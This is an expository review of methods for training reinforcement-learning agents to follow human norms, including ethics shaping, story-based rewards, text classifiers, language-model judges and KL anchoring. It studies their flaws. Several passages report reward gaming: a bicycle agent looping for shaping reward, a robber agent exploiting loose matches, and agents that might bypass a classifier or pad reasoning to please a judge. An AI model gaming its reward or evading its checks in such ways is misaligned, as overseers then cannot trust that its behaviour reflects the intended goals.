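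The method can also improve on what people do. Of 100 drivers on the 30 mph roads measured in Britain, 57 would keep to the limit and 43 would speed. With that majority of 14, ethics shaping would push the agent to keep to the limit almost every time. At 5 a.m., however, 70 would speed and 30 would not. With a majority of 40 for speeding, keeping to the limit has a probability of less than one in $10^{50}$, and ethics shaping penalises the agent for obeying the law. The formula removes a minority's habits whether they are good or bad.

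Wu and Lin use data from people with many different goals. These people should behave differently, so whatever behaviour they still share is more likely to be a norm than a by-product of one particular goal. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not filter out bad habits that people have whatever their goal, such as speeding.

It also works poorly with a formula that magnifies small differences. Suppose 100 people reach a fork where both streets are equally good, and each person chooses at random. They split exactly 50–50 only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, one street leads by at least two people, and typically by around ten, so the formula gives the other street a probability below 0.3%. With a threshold of 1%, the agent would be penalised for taking a street that is just as good.

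*Policy Shaping* contains another formula that would be kinder to the polite customer. It gives the probability that an action is right without assuming that only one can be:

$$\frac{C^{\Delta_a}}{C^{\Delta_a} + (1-C)^{\Delta_a}}$$

With the original counts, waiting is almost certainly right, asking to go ahead is right with probability 0.95, and pushing in, which nobody did, gets 0.5. An action is no longer rated as probably wrong just because another is more popular. But if a tenth customer had pushed in, that single record would have raised the probability that pushing in is right to 0.95. Under either formula, counts of what people did can't distinguish an acceptable uncommon action from an unacceptable one. The designer also needs someone to say which actions were wrong, as the teacher did in the setting the formulas were made for.

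### Three experiments with simulated people

Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping in three small simulations. In each, they compared it with training the same learning algorithm, SARSA, on the task reward alone.

In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid from one corner to a carton of milk in the opposite corner. Sixteen babies are on the grid, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts the baby, and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it. The task reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other move, so the babies don't affect it. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than it did without shaping, and it learned to reach the milk about as quickly.

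The robot even comforted more babies than the simulated people who supplied the data. Wu and Lin attribute this to planning. Reinforcement learning passes the value of a later reward back to earlier moves, so the robot can choose a route past several crying babies. The simulated people walked at random and responded only to babies next to them. It is unsurprising that a planner did better, but the result does show that an agent can combine isolated good actions into behaviour that is more consistent than any of its examples.

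Grab a Milk is an easy test of whether an agent will follow a norm when breaking it could earn more task reward. The grid has 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, each 18 steps long, and all earn the same task reward. Wu and Lin note that some routes should both avoid the quiet babies and comfort many of the crying ones. If such a route is also one of the shortest, even a tiny shaping reward is enough to make the agent choose it. The pharmacy robot has a harder choice because the decent route takes longer.

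In Driving and Avoiding, the agent drives a car that is faster than all the others on the road. There are other cars in every lane and wounded cats lying in some lanes. The agent can go straight or move one lane to either side, and it observes which lane it is in and the distances to the nearest car and cat in that lane and the neighbouring ones. It loses 20 points for a collision and earns 0.5 for driving straight. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit. Averaged over 150 runs, it did not significantly change the number of collisions or the total reward.

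The goals in this task can conflict, because the car sometimes has to hit either a cat or another car. The simulated human data followed a rule of avoiding cats first and collisions second. Wu and Lin explain that the cats represent people, such as someone injured in an accident. This makes the priority easier to defend, since many drivers would surely reverse it for actual cats.

Driving and Rescuing replaces the cats with elderly people who have dementia and are stranded in traffic. The car rescues them by driving through their positions, which takes no time in this simulation. The shaped agent rescued many more people than the unshaped one, with a slightly lower total reward and about the same number of collisions. Rescuing is harder than avoiding because there are several ways around a cat but only one way to reach a person. The same algorithm learned to steer away from cats in one task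 and towards people in the other, so the norm must have come from the data.

Wu and Lin simulated the human data in all three experiments, using programs that moved largely at random while following ethical rules. In Grab a Milk, for example, the simulated people avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones with probability 0.95. This design guaranteed two of the method's assumptions. Most people behaved ethically because they were programmed to, and their records could be read correctly because they occupied the same grid or road as the agent and had the same moves available. Camera footage of a shopping street would first have to be translated into states and actions that a robot could use, and the experiments did not test that step.

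The experiments also don't test the main practical claim, that ethics shaping spares designers the work of listing norms. Wu and Lin had to write the norms down to generate the data. Since they could program a simulated person to avoid quiet babies, they could also have given the robot a penalty for hitting them. Comparing ethics shaping with that penalty would have shown whether learning a norm from human data works less well than specifying it directly. This omission is common in the field. Vishwanath and colleagues, whose review includes ethics shaping, found that research teams rarely shared test settings and generally compared their methods with baselines that didn't try to represent ethics.

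In the empty squares of the grid, the random walkers should have produced many small majorities for one direction by chance, which the formula would have turned into near-certainties. Yet the robot still learned to find the milk at about the normal speed. Wu and Lin report the best results they found over different values of $c_n$, $c_p$ and two learning settings, so the selected coefficients may have kept false penalties too small to matter. To choose the best coefficients on real data, a designer would need a measure of ethical behaviour that doesn't depend on the counts.

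Critics of inverse reinforcement learning had pointed out that some norms depend on what the agent has already done. For example, taking medicine off the premises is fine after paying for it, but theft before. Wu and Lin reply that ethics shaping can use only the most recent records in each state, so that the human policy follows changing customs. This would help if a town changed its rules about queueing, but the agent still couldn't take into account whether it had already paid unless the designer included that fact in the state.

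### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Researchers used shaping rewards, mainly to speed up learning, long before anyone proposed them for ethics. An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task may wander for a long time before finding it. Small rewards along the way can guide the agent, but they can also mislead it. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, because it could collect the shaping reward repeatedly that way.

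Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, each potential enters the total twice with opposite signs, and everything between the two ends cancels:

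$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the policy that was best before shaping is still best afterwards. The paper also shows that the condition is necessary: without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may change which policy is best. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless too.)

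This guarantee is a problem for a designer who wants to add a norm. In the first section's example, stealing the medicine was worth about 4.8 points to the robot and paying for it about 2.5. Suppose the designer gives standing in the queue a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of zero, with $\gamma$ at 0.9. The robot earns $0.9 \times 5$, or 4.5 points, when it joins the queue. When it leaves one step later, it loses 5 points, which discounting reduces to 4.5. The gain and loss cancel, so paying is still worth about 2.5 points and stealing about 4.8. Potential-based shaping might help the robot find the pharmacy sooner, but the robot will still steal the medicine once it has learned enough.

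Ethics shaping has to violate the condition to work. It gives the agent extra reward for an action and doesn't subtract it later, so the designer can no longer be sure that the best policy under the combined reward is one that anybody wanted.

The same trade-off applies to demonstrations of the task itself. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping* (2015), built a potential out of them. It is high for an action in a given state if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state. In symbols,

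$$\Phi(s,a) = \max_{s_d}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(s-s_d)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-s_d)}$$

where $s_d$ ranges over the states in which the demonstrator took action $a$. The potential is 1 in a demonstrated state and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by $\Sigma$. Because the potential now depends on actions as well as states, the reward becomes $\gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$, and earlier work had extended the guarantee to this form.

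An agent learning to balance a pole on a moving cart learned much faster with a 128-step demonstration than with the task reward alone. Very long demonstrations helped less than they should have. The demonstrator, a trained agent, made 5% of its moves at random, and these accumulated because the method uses each recorded step separately. Two other methods did better because they first summarised the demonstrations with a classifier, which smoothed out the random moves.

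In a version of Super Mario Bros, Brys and colleagues used the potential only to set the agent's initial values. They tried demonstrations from four sources: a poorly trained agent that averaged 962 points, a hand-written program that averaged 1,250, a person who averaged 1,924 and a well-trained agent that averaged 2,619. The new agent learned faster with a single run from any of these sources than with no demonstration, and it finished with policies as good as those of the other methods. The human demonstrations were so inconsistent that directly copying them gave the worst results of the four, but they still helped the new agent learn.

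Poor demonstrations did no lasting harm because the game's score defined success, and the agent could always consult it. This design is right when the task reward is complete and the demonstrators are only clumsy. If the reward ignores the pharmacist's interests, however, the agent learns to discard the demonstrators' honesty along with their mistakes. It might still behave like them if training stops early, but with more training it would gradually stop doing so.

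### Later criticism and related tests

Nobody appears to have repeated ethics shaping with recorded human behaviour. Later work has mostly criticised the general practice of adding an ethical reward to a task reward, or proposed a replacement for it.

A weighted sum of the two rewards may not guarantee ethical behaviour, because the outcome depends heavily on their relative size. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no study using such a sum that could guarantee it. Suppose the robot at the pharmacy receives an ethical penalty of 1 for stealing. Multiplying the penalty by 3 makes paying the better choice. But if someone later raises the reward for the medicine from 10 to 100, the advantage of stealing grows to about 22 points, and the tripled penalty no longer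 prevents it.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that a large enough weight always exists, provided that the environment is finite and ethical behaviour is possible in it, and they gave an algorithm for finding the smallest one. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to several values in a chosen order, such as safety before comfort. The 2021 proof assumes a fixed ethical reward that someone has already specified correctly. In ethics shaping, the reward shrinks as the agent comes to resemble people, and it is correct only if rare actions are wrong. If that reward penalises a rare but good action, such as the nurse's checking, a guarantee that the agent will obey it can do harm as well as good.

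In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) warn, citing Wu and Lin, that combining ethical concerns into a single reward can create perverse incentives and hide trade-offs. In Grab a Milk, for instance, a robot could run over one quiet baby to reach two crying ones and still earn a net gain in shaping reward. The total would not show this. Ghasemi and Crowley propose keeping a separate score for each value so that such trade-offs stay visible. The paper presents an argument and a research agenda but no experiment, and it concedes that standard reinforcement learning may still require combining the scores into one number.

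*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (August 2026) trained agents with a penalty modelled on guilt and measured success partly by the KL divergence between human choices and the agent's. People in its comparison data chose the safe option over the risky one 48.4% of the time, and the best-matching agent did so 45.9% of the time, a divergence of about 0.001 nats. An agent that always chose the safe option would have had an infinite divergence, because people sometimes took the risk. Matching people is a reasonable target for a model of human behaviour, but a designer of a medical robot would probably prefer the agent that always chose the safe option. Ethics shaping would treat the same data very differently. The risky option would lead by 32 in 1,000 such choices, and the ethics-shaping formula would then give the safe option almost no chance.

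*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) trained a decision system for self-driving cars on human preferences and compared the result with formal ethical theories. When the target was utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total consequences, adding human feedback made the system follow the theory less closely, and removing the feedback restored its accuracy. The paper concludes that the system had learned ethics as people practise it. Wu and Lin, who want an agent to learn ordinary people's ethics, would find it encouraging that the system picked up the human pattern so clearly. But the system also learned the ways people depart from the theory, and a designer who considers those departures mistakes would have to correct them before training begins.

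## Rewards from crowdsourced stories and labelled examples

The action counts used in ethics shaping don't record what happened before each action or whether anyone thought it was right. Stories show the order of events, such as a customer paying for medicine before taking it home. Labelled examples record whether someone judged the conduct good or bad. Researchers have made rewards from both kinds of data, though stories largely lack these judgements and labelled examples largely lack the events leading up to an action.

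### Turning sixty stories into a reward

Harrison and Riedl designed their story-based system, Quixote, for people who want to create video game characters but can't program. They tested it in Robbery World, a simulated bank with a robber called John, a teller called Sally, and the police. Quixote controls all the characters and at each step chooses one of 97 actions, such as John showing Sally a gun or Sally pressing the alarm. The scene ends when John leaves with the money, when the police arrest him, or when he dies.

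The raw material was 60 stories about how a bank robbery would go, which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had written for an earlier project. The writers had to use simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns. In one story, John shows Sally his gun and demands the money, Sally hands it over and calls the police, and John is convicted of robbery.

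Quixote groups sentences that mean roughly the same thing into events, and discards any sentence that fits no group. It then works out the orders in which the events can happen and generates a set of plots. The 60 stories produced about 350,000 plots. Most differed only in the order of events, and no more than 60 can be stories that somebody told.

The next step is to match the events to actions in the game. Quixote represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence. It does the same for the name of each action. The similarity between an event $E$ and an action $A$ is then

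$$\mathrm{sim}(E,A) = \frac{1}{n_E}\sum_{e \in E} \cos(e, A)$$

where $n_E$ is the number of sentences in the event and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. An event and an action match if their similarity is above a threshold that the designer sets. Quixote deletes events that match no action from every plot.

Finally, it merges the plots into a trajectory tree, in which each path from the root to the tip of a branch is one plot. The agent's state includes its current position in the tree. If the agent takes an action that matches the next event, it moves along the branch and earns 2 points multiplied by the similarity. It loses 1 point for any other action.

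The agent's state includes its position in the tree, so the same action can be right at one moment and wrong at another. In a tree made from stories about pharmacies, the agent would earn points for taking the medicine after paying and lose a point for taking it before. The tree also keeps the agent from endlessly entering and leaving the bank, since entering earns points only when it advances the plot.

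Quixote's reward, unlike that of ethics shaping, doesn't depend on majorities. The agent can earn as much for following a plot that one person told as for one that fifty people told, provided both plots remain after the data is cleaned. It earns points for every event it matches, so it also has a reason to prefer long plots to short ones.

Harrison and Riedl chose the values 2 and −1 because these gave acceptable results in practice. So some hand-tuning remains even when the rest of the reward comes from stories. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, describe this kind of trial and error as the normal way to design rewards. They cite a survey in which researchers' penalties for a self-driving car colliding ranged from −10 to −1,000.

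### What the agents did in the bank

Harrison and Riedl first trained agents without any stories. When the only reward was for reaching the end of the scene, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he took anything. When the reward was for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and walked out without dealing with anyone. Both sequences were efficient, but neither resembled a robbery that a person would describe.

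The researchers then matched events to actions by hand, and the agent acted out one of the plots from the stories. When they matched events to actions automatically, the result depended on the threshold.

| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery in which the police never appear |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Nearly the same robbery as with matching by hand |
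| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | A robbery in which showing the gun stands in for many other events |

At 0.8, Quixote found no match between the police's actions and the events involving the police, so it deleted those events. At 0.7, it still found no match for the police arriving or for Sally taking the money from the register. The agent learned to include both anyway, apparently because later events in the plot required them. Reinforcement learning has the advantage that it can fill in steps that the storytellers or the matching left out.

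At a threshold of 0.6, Quixote accepted matches that made no sense. For example, no action in the game corresponds to "John sees Sally", but Quixote had to accept any action that was similar enough. John could advance many parts of the plot by showing Sally his gun, earning at least 1.2 points each time. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a review of ways to teach norms to agents, warns more generally that methods based on modified rewards assume the agent will comply in good faith, when in practice agents tend to find loopholes.

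Harrison and Riedl counted a policy as consistent if its best sequence of actions matched a plot used in training. All the story-trained agents passed this test, including the one with the gun, whose behaviour the researchers thought most people would find unnatural. The test is weak because the threshold also determines which plots are available to match. Harrison and Riedl did not ask anyone to watch and rate the robberies.

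### Believable robbers

Quixote was meant to produce believable characters. Harrison and Riedl write once that the stories define a space of believable behaviours and twice that they define a space of acceptable ones. The difference may not matter in a video game, where a convincing robber is a good character. But the storytellers had only described a plausible robbery, so the difference matters a great deal in a system meant to keep an agent from doing harm.

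Several of the story writers may well have disapproved of John, as the story that ends with his conviction suggests. But Quixote has no way to use that disapproval. It rewards pulling out a gun and arresting the gunman by the same formula, because each is the next event in a story. At a threshold of 0.8, the agent learned to carry out the crime but did not learn the punishment, because of how closely the words in some sentences resembled the names of some actions.

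A designer could avoid this by asking for different stories. People who describe an ordinary trip to the pharmacy will mostly describe customers who wait and pay, so the believable conduct is also acceptable. But then much of the moral judgement comes from the designer's choice of topic. This approach also makes it harder to cover situations where people disagree about what to do, or where characters in the stories people like to tell act differently from how those people would want a machine to act.

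### Labels from a children's magazine

Unlike the robbery stories, the magazine feature *Goofus & Gallant* shows which behaviour is good and which is bad, because Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. For *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from comics published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a classifier couldn't get every answer right by looking for the word "Goofus". They trained several classifiers on half the sentences and tested them on the rest.

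The best classifier, a version of the language model BERT, matched the comic's answer for 90.8% of the test sentences. Twenty people doing the same task matched it 81.8% of the time. The classifier presumably did better because it had been trained on the comic's conventions, so its score is evidence that it learned the comic's norms, which differ slightly from the participants' norms.

An agent needs a classifier that also works on other kinds of text, so the researchers tested theirs on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s guide for fiction writers, and on summaries of science fiction. Without further training, the best accuracy was 74.1% on *Plotto* and 73.1% on science fiction, from two different models. The precision and recall figures for *Plotto* imply that about 74% of its sentences had the same label. Always choosing that label would therefore have been right about as often, but it would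 have missed every sentence with the less common label, whereas the classifier found just over half of them. On science fiction, always choosing the more common label would have been right about 63% of the time.

Another problem is that the labels for the new texts may reflect what is typical more than what is acceptable. To label *Plotto*, the researchers asked crowd workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. A nurse who skips a check would surprise nobody on a ward where everyone skips it, even if skipping it is unacceptable.

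The classifier also processes only one sentence at a time, as the researchers acknowledge. "He took the medicine and left the shop" could describe a purchase or a theft. Quixote's tree could distinguish the two by the events that came before, but it had no label marking which was wrong.

### Multiplying a reward by a score

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the BERT classifier to train agents. They report that it was 83% and 85% accurate on the two new kinds of text without further training, but in the original paper it reaches that level only after further training. The classifier judges sentences, so they asked 50 crowd workers to describe how someone would perform each action and kept three descriptions per action. Each time the agent acted, the program gave the classifier one of the three at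 random.

The classifier gives two numbers for each description: $L_{\text{norm}}$, which is higher the more the description resembles Gallant's conduct, and $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$, which is higher the more it resembles Goofus's. Either can be negative. Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of combining these scores with the task. Two of them change the reward $R$ that the agent receives:

$$R' = R \times L_{\text{norm}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad R' = R \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

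Suppose the difference between the two scores is 2 for a polite way of doing something and −2 for a rude way. If the step has a task reward of 1, multiplying it by the difference gives the polite way 2 points and the rude way −2, as the designer would want. If the task reward is 0, both get 0. If the task reward is −1, the polite way gets −2 and the rude way gets 2, so an agent that loses a point for getting the medicine would do best to be rude.

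Multiplying the task reward by the score therefore works only on steps where the task reward is positive. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so the agent could behave badly at every earlier step without penalty as long as its last action sounded polite. Adding the score to the reward would avoid both problems, but Al Nahian and colleagues considered such sums hard to tune.

Their third method is a form of policy shaping and leaves the reward alone. The agent's neural network gives each action $a$ a raw score $L_a$, and the probability of choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of its score. The method multiplies the raw scores by the classifier's judgement before the agent chooses:

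$$L'_a = L_a \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

This formula also goes wrong when the raw scores are negative. Suppose an agent at the pharmacy is equally likely to queue or push in, and the classifier's judgement is 2 for queueing and −2 for pushing in. If both raw scores are 1, they become 2 and −2, and the agent queues 98% of the time. If both are −1, the agent's original behaviour is the same, but the scores become −2 and 2, and it pushes in 98% of the time. Griffith and colleagues multiplied probabilities, which are never negative, so their version of policy shaping doesn't have this fault.

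The network also trains on the task reward alone. If pushing in earns more reward, the network could in principle learn a negative raw score for that action, which the multiplication would turn into a high probability. An agent that trains with the classifier in place may learn to bypass the classifier.

### Three small worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues tested the methods in three text-based worlds, where the agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks from a list of commands. For comparison, they trained the same kind of agent on the task reward alone.

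In Playground World, the agent has to collect its sports gear, put it on and join a team meeting before a game. It can also help its teammates or interrupt them, but neither affects the task. In Superhero World, the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. It can do this quickly by beating an informant and shooting the robbers, or more slowly by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender. All the agents reached the maximum task score in both worlds.

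The comparison agent in Superhero World preferred the violent route. The two agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful one, and the policy-shaping agent took it more than half the time. Multiplication could work here because both routes lead to steps with a positive task reward.

In Clerk World, the agent works in a post office and earns points for stamping forms. Each time it helps a customer or colleague, it loses the chance to earn points for one form. The agents with multiplied rewards hardly ever helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the extra reward for helping was too small to make up for the lost points. If helping carried no task reward, as their description implies, the formula made the extra reward zero, and raising the classifier's scores would not have changed that.

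The policy-shaping agent did help, but its task score fell to about 40% of the highest score observed. Helping may not explain all of the drop, since the researchers note that the score declined late in training without any rise in helping. Whether 40% is too low also depends on what the unstamped forms were for, which we can't determine from a simulated post office.

The behavioural results for Playground World are harder to interpret. Two of the norm-trained agents chose "normative" actions about 40% of the time. Al Nahian and colleagues counted an action as normative if it was neither on the shortest route to the goal nor a cause of failure, a definition that, read literally, includes annoying a teammate.

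### Shooting robbers and walking south

The wording of the descriptions changed what the agents did. Al Nahian and colleagues trained one of the reward-multiplying agents in Superhero World three times, with the same available actions and task reward but a different set of descriptions each time. Two of the resulting agents strongly preferred the peaceful actions, and the third mixed peaceful and violent ones.

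The average scores for individual actions show how far the classifier could stray from ordinary judgement. (These are rescaled, so they lie between 0 and 1.)

| Action | Score for acceptable | Score for unacceptable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | +0.127 |
| Aid a customer or colleague | 0.360 | 0.250 | +0.110 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| Persuade the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
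| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Walk south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

By these averages, annoying teammates ranks above helping somebody, shooting robbers ranks slightly above talking them into surrendering, and walking south ranks below beating a man for information. This is partly because the classifier scored the crowd's sentences rather than the acts themselves. Al Nahian and colleagues noticed that people sometimes used loaded words for neutral actions, such as going somewhere or waiting, and left them out where they would be expected, as with the shooting. The training data, from a children's magazine, are another likely cause because they offer little guidance on gunfights.

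The researchers sensibly used crowd-written descriptions so that their own wording couldn't bias the results. But a deployed agent would also need a person or program to describe each action before the classifier could classify it, and a description that made theft sound like collecting a parcel would get the theft approved.

### From text adventures to a trained conscience

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), a larger test from the same period, used 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' code and marked each morally significant event. Of the actions that earned points when experts played the games, 17.2% were immoral.

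Hendrycks and colleagues trained a language model on short everyday scenarios to recognise immoral actions. Whenever the model's score for an action passed a threshold, they subtracted 10 from the value the agent assigned to it. This method, called policy shaping, in effect banned the action. Average immorality per game fell from 3.13 to 1.90, a reduction of 39%, though the text of the paper gives 64%. It fell to 0.13 when they used the annotators' labels instead of the model's. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action worked less well, with averages of 2.15 using the model and 1.26 using the annotators' labels. But this penalty was also milder than the ban, so the comparison doesn't show that policy shaping is the better method.

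The improvement barely reduced the agents' progress through the games, but they earned less than 4% of the available score with or without it. Agents that make so little progress have seldom had to choose between winning and behaving well.

More capable agents do face that choice, as results on the later MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a collection of 134 text-based games, show. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents to score points in ten of the games and then steered them with classifiers that recognise deception, killing, stealing and other violations. They mixed the agent's probabilities with the classifier's:

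$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

Mixing avoids the trouble with negative scores, but it can't rule out any action unless $\alpha$ is 1. If the agent would steal with probability 0.9 and the classifier gives stealing a probability of 0.01, an agent that follows an equal mixture of the two still steals about 46% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities, as Griffith and colleagues did, would reduce this to about 8%.

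Mujtaba and colleagues compared their agents with one penalised for harmful actions throughout training, a method from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Equal mixture with the classifier | 15.6 | 100 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9 | 95 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 |
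| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |

The equal mixture reduced violations to the level of random play but lost nearly half of the points. The agent trained with a penalty kept 93% of its points and committed only slightly more violations. It had probably learned other routes to a high score, whereas an agent steered after training can only deviate, step by step, from a plan learned without regard to the norms. The researchers nevertheless present steering as the better method because it needs no retraining and can target a particular kind of violation. Steering against killing alone cut killing to half the level of random play, while the penalty during training left it at about the same level as random play.

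Both methods depend on labelled examples from similar games. The classifiers were correct about 89% of the time on average. The designer of a hospital robot has no comparable set of labelled examples, which is one reason researchers have turned to general-purpose language models as judges.

### Language models as judges

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, start with an agent that has already learned its task. They have a language model rate each available action from five ethical perspectives, based on consequences, duty, virtue, care for others and social justice. They then combine the ratings into one probability for each action and use it as a shaping reward. The designer doesn't have to collect stories or labels for the task, because the language model replaces human feedback.

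Dubey and colleagues combine the answers with a technique for merging readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to a reading that conflicts with the others, on the assumption that the sensor is probably faulty. Suppose an action scores 0.8 from four perspectives and 0.1 from the fifth. A plain average would be 0.66, and the technique produces a higher score because it gives the fifth perspective less weight. The assumption is reasonable for thermometers, but in ethics the lone objection may be the important one, for example if the plan benefits nearly everyone but betrays one patient's trust. Sensors also tend to fail separately, while all five perspectives come from the same language model and may share its mistakes.

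Other researchers ask a model to judge the agent's reasons as well as its choices. *MoralReason* (2025) builds on 680 morally ambiguous scenarios annotated by people and describes a reward for decisions and reasoning that fit a stated ethical theory. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, had a language model play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The reward was the game's payoff plus half the score a second language model gave for the quality of the player's moral reasoning.

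After this training, the largest of Singh's models scored 66.5% on 200 questions from ETHICS, a standard test of moral judgement, down from 78.0%. The judge may not have caused the drop, because a moral reward based only on the player's actions led to the same score. A model a third of the size improved slightly, from 81.0% to 83.5%. A reward for moral behaviour in one game may therefore not improve moral judgement elsewhere.

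Singh didn't compare the judge's scores with human judgements and acknowledges that this matters. An agent might learn to write things that score well, such as the name of an ethical theory, without changing what it does. The judge's scores were also almost constant for the smallest model in Singh's comparison. An agent learns from differences in reward, so it learns very little from scores that barely vary.

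Unlike the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier, language models can take in a long description of what has happened so far, but they may still fail to apply a norm they know. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether systems that plan a robot's actions follow unstated social norms. The same language model complied more often when given a description of the relevant details of the scene, or a cue written for that scene, than when given general norms retrieved from a collection. *NormAct* concludes that retrieval alone doesn't ensure that norms guide the task at hand. A robot may have the rule about waiting one's turn and still not recognise that the people near the counter are a queue.

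*NormGym* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can work out the unfamiliar norms of a community. The agents learned only from their own violations, not from watching other agents comply with or break the rules. By contrast, a new customer at a pharmacy can usually learn where to queue by watching one person join the back of the line. Training the agents to predict which actions were permissible helped somewhat, but did little to improve their ability to learn from others.

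## Keeping an agent close to a model of human behaviour

A rule about queues is little use to a robot that can't recognise a queue. Without that rule, a model trained on recorded human behaviour can still predict, from what the robot can observe at the counter, that people in its position usually stand still. An anchor policy uses such predictions without turning them into a reward for the agent to maximise.

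### Fit, freeze and penalise

The anchor is usually a cloned human model, which the designer freezes before a new agent starts to learn the task. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\tau$ is the anchor, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[D(s)\big]$$

where $D(s)$ is the KL divergence between the two policies in state $s$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent ignores people altogether. As $\lambda$ grows, it becomes more and more like a copy of the anchor.

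The second average is taken over the states the agent reaches, which may differ from the ones people were recorded in. The penalty therefore applies everywhere the agent goes, but the anchor's prediction may be little better than a guess in states no person ever visited.

### The order of the two distributions

Suppose human drivers approaching a stopped lorry always brake, while the agent brakes 90% of the time and swerves the other 10%. The KL divergence is $1 \times \ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105 nats, if the human distribution comes first. It is infinite if the agent's distribution comes first, because the sum then includes the term $0.1 \ln(0.1/0)$.

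The penalties swap if people swerve 10% of the time and the agent always brakes. Putting the agent first then gives 0.105 nats, and putting people first gives infinity. The agent-first order heavily penalises the agent for taking actions that people never take, and the human-first order heavily penalises it for leaving out actions that people do take.

The order makes a large difference when bad behaviour earns more reward. Suppose stealing the medicine is worth 2 points more than paying for it, people steal on one visit in 100, and $\lambda$ is 1. With the agent first, the best policy multiplies each human probability by $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the action's value, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The odds of stealing rise from 1 in 99 by a factor of $e^2$, so the agent steals on 7% of visits. With people first, the best policy steals on 51% of visits. If no person ever stole,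 the agent would never steal with the agent first, but would still steal on 50% of visits with people first.

The agent-first order also penalises an agent less for behaving better than people do. On Britain's 30 mph roads, where 43% of drivers exceed the limit, an agent that never speeds has an agent-first divergence of $\ln(1/0.57)$, or 0.56 nats. Its human-first divergence is infinite, so the agent would have to speed at least occasionally to keep that penalty finite.

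Developers who fine-tune language models usually put the agent first and use a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning as the anchor. Driving researchers have used both orders. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) put the agent first in their main method. They tried both orders in a comparison method, reported whichever did better, and found that the choice did not affect their main conclusions. Training became unstable in one version, so they kept the anchor's probabilities from falling below $10^{-20}$. With that floor, the agent that swerves 10% of the time would have a divergence of about 4.3 nats instead of infinity.

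### Conventions in Diplomacy

Keeping an agent close to a model of human behaviour is most clearly justified when the agent has to cooperate with people. Many agents learn by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. This works well in chess, where a sound strategy holds up against any opponent. But Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that cooperation can rest on many different conventions and people use only a few of them, so agents that invented a language together, for example, would almost certainly not invent English.

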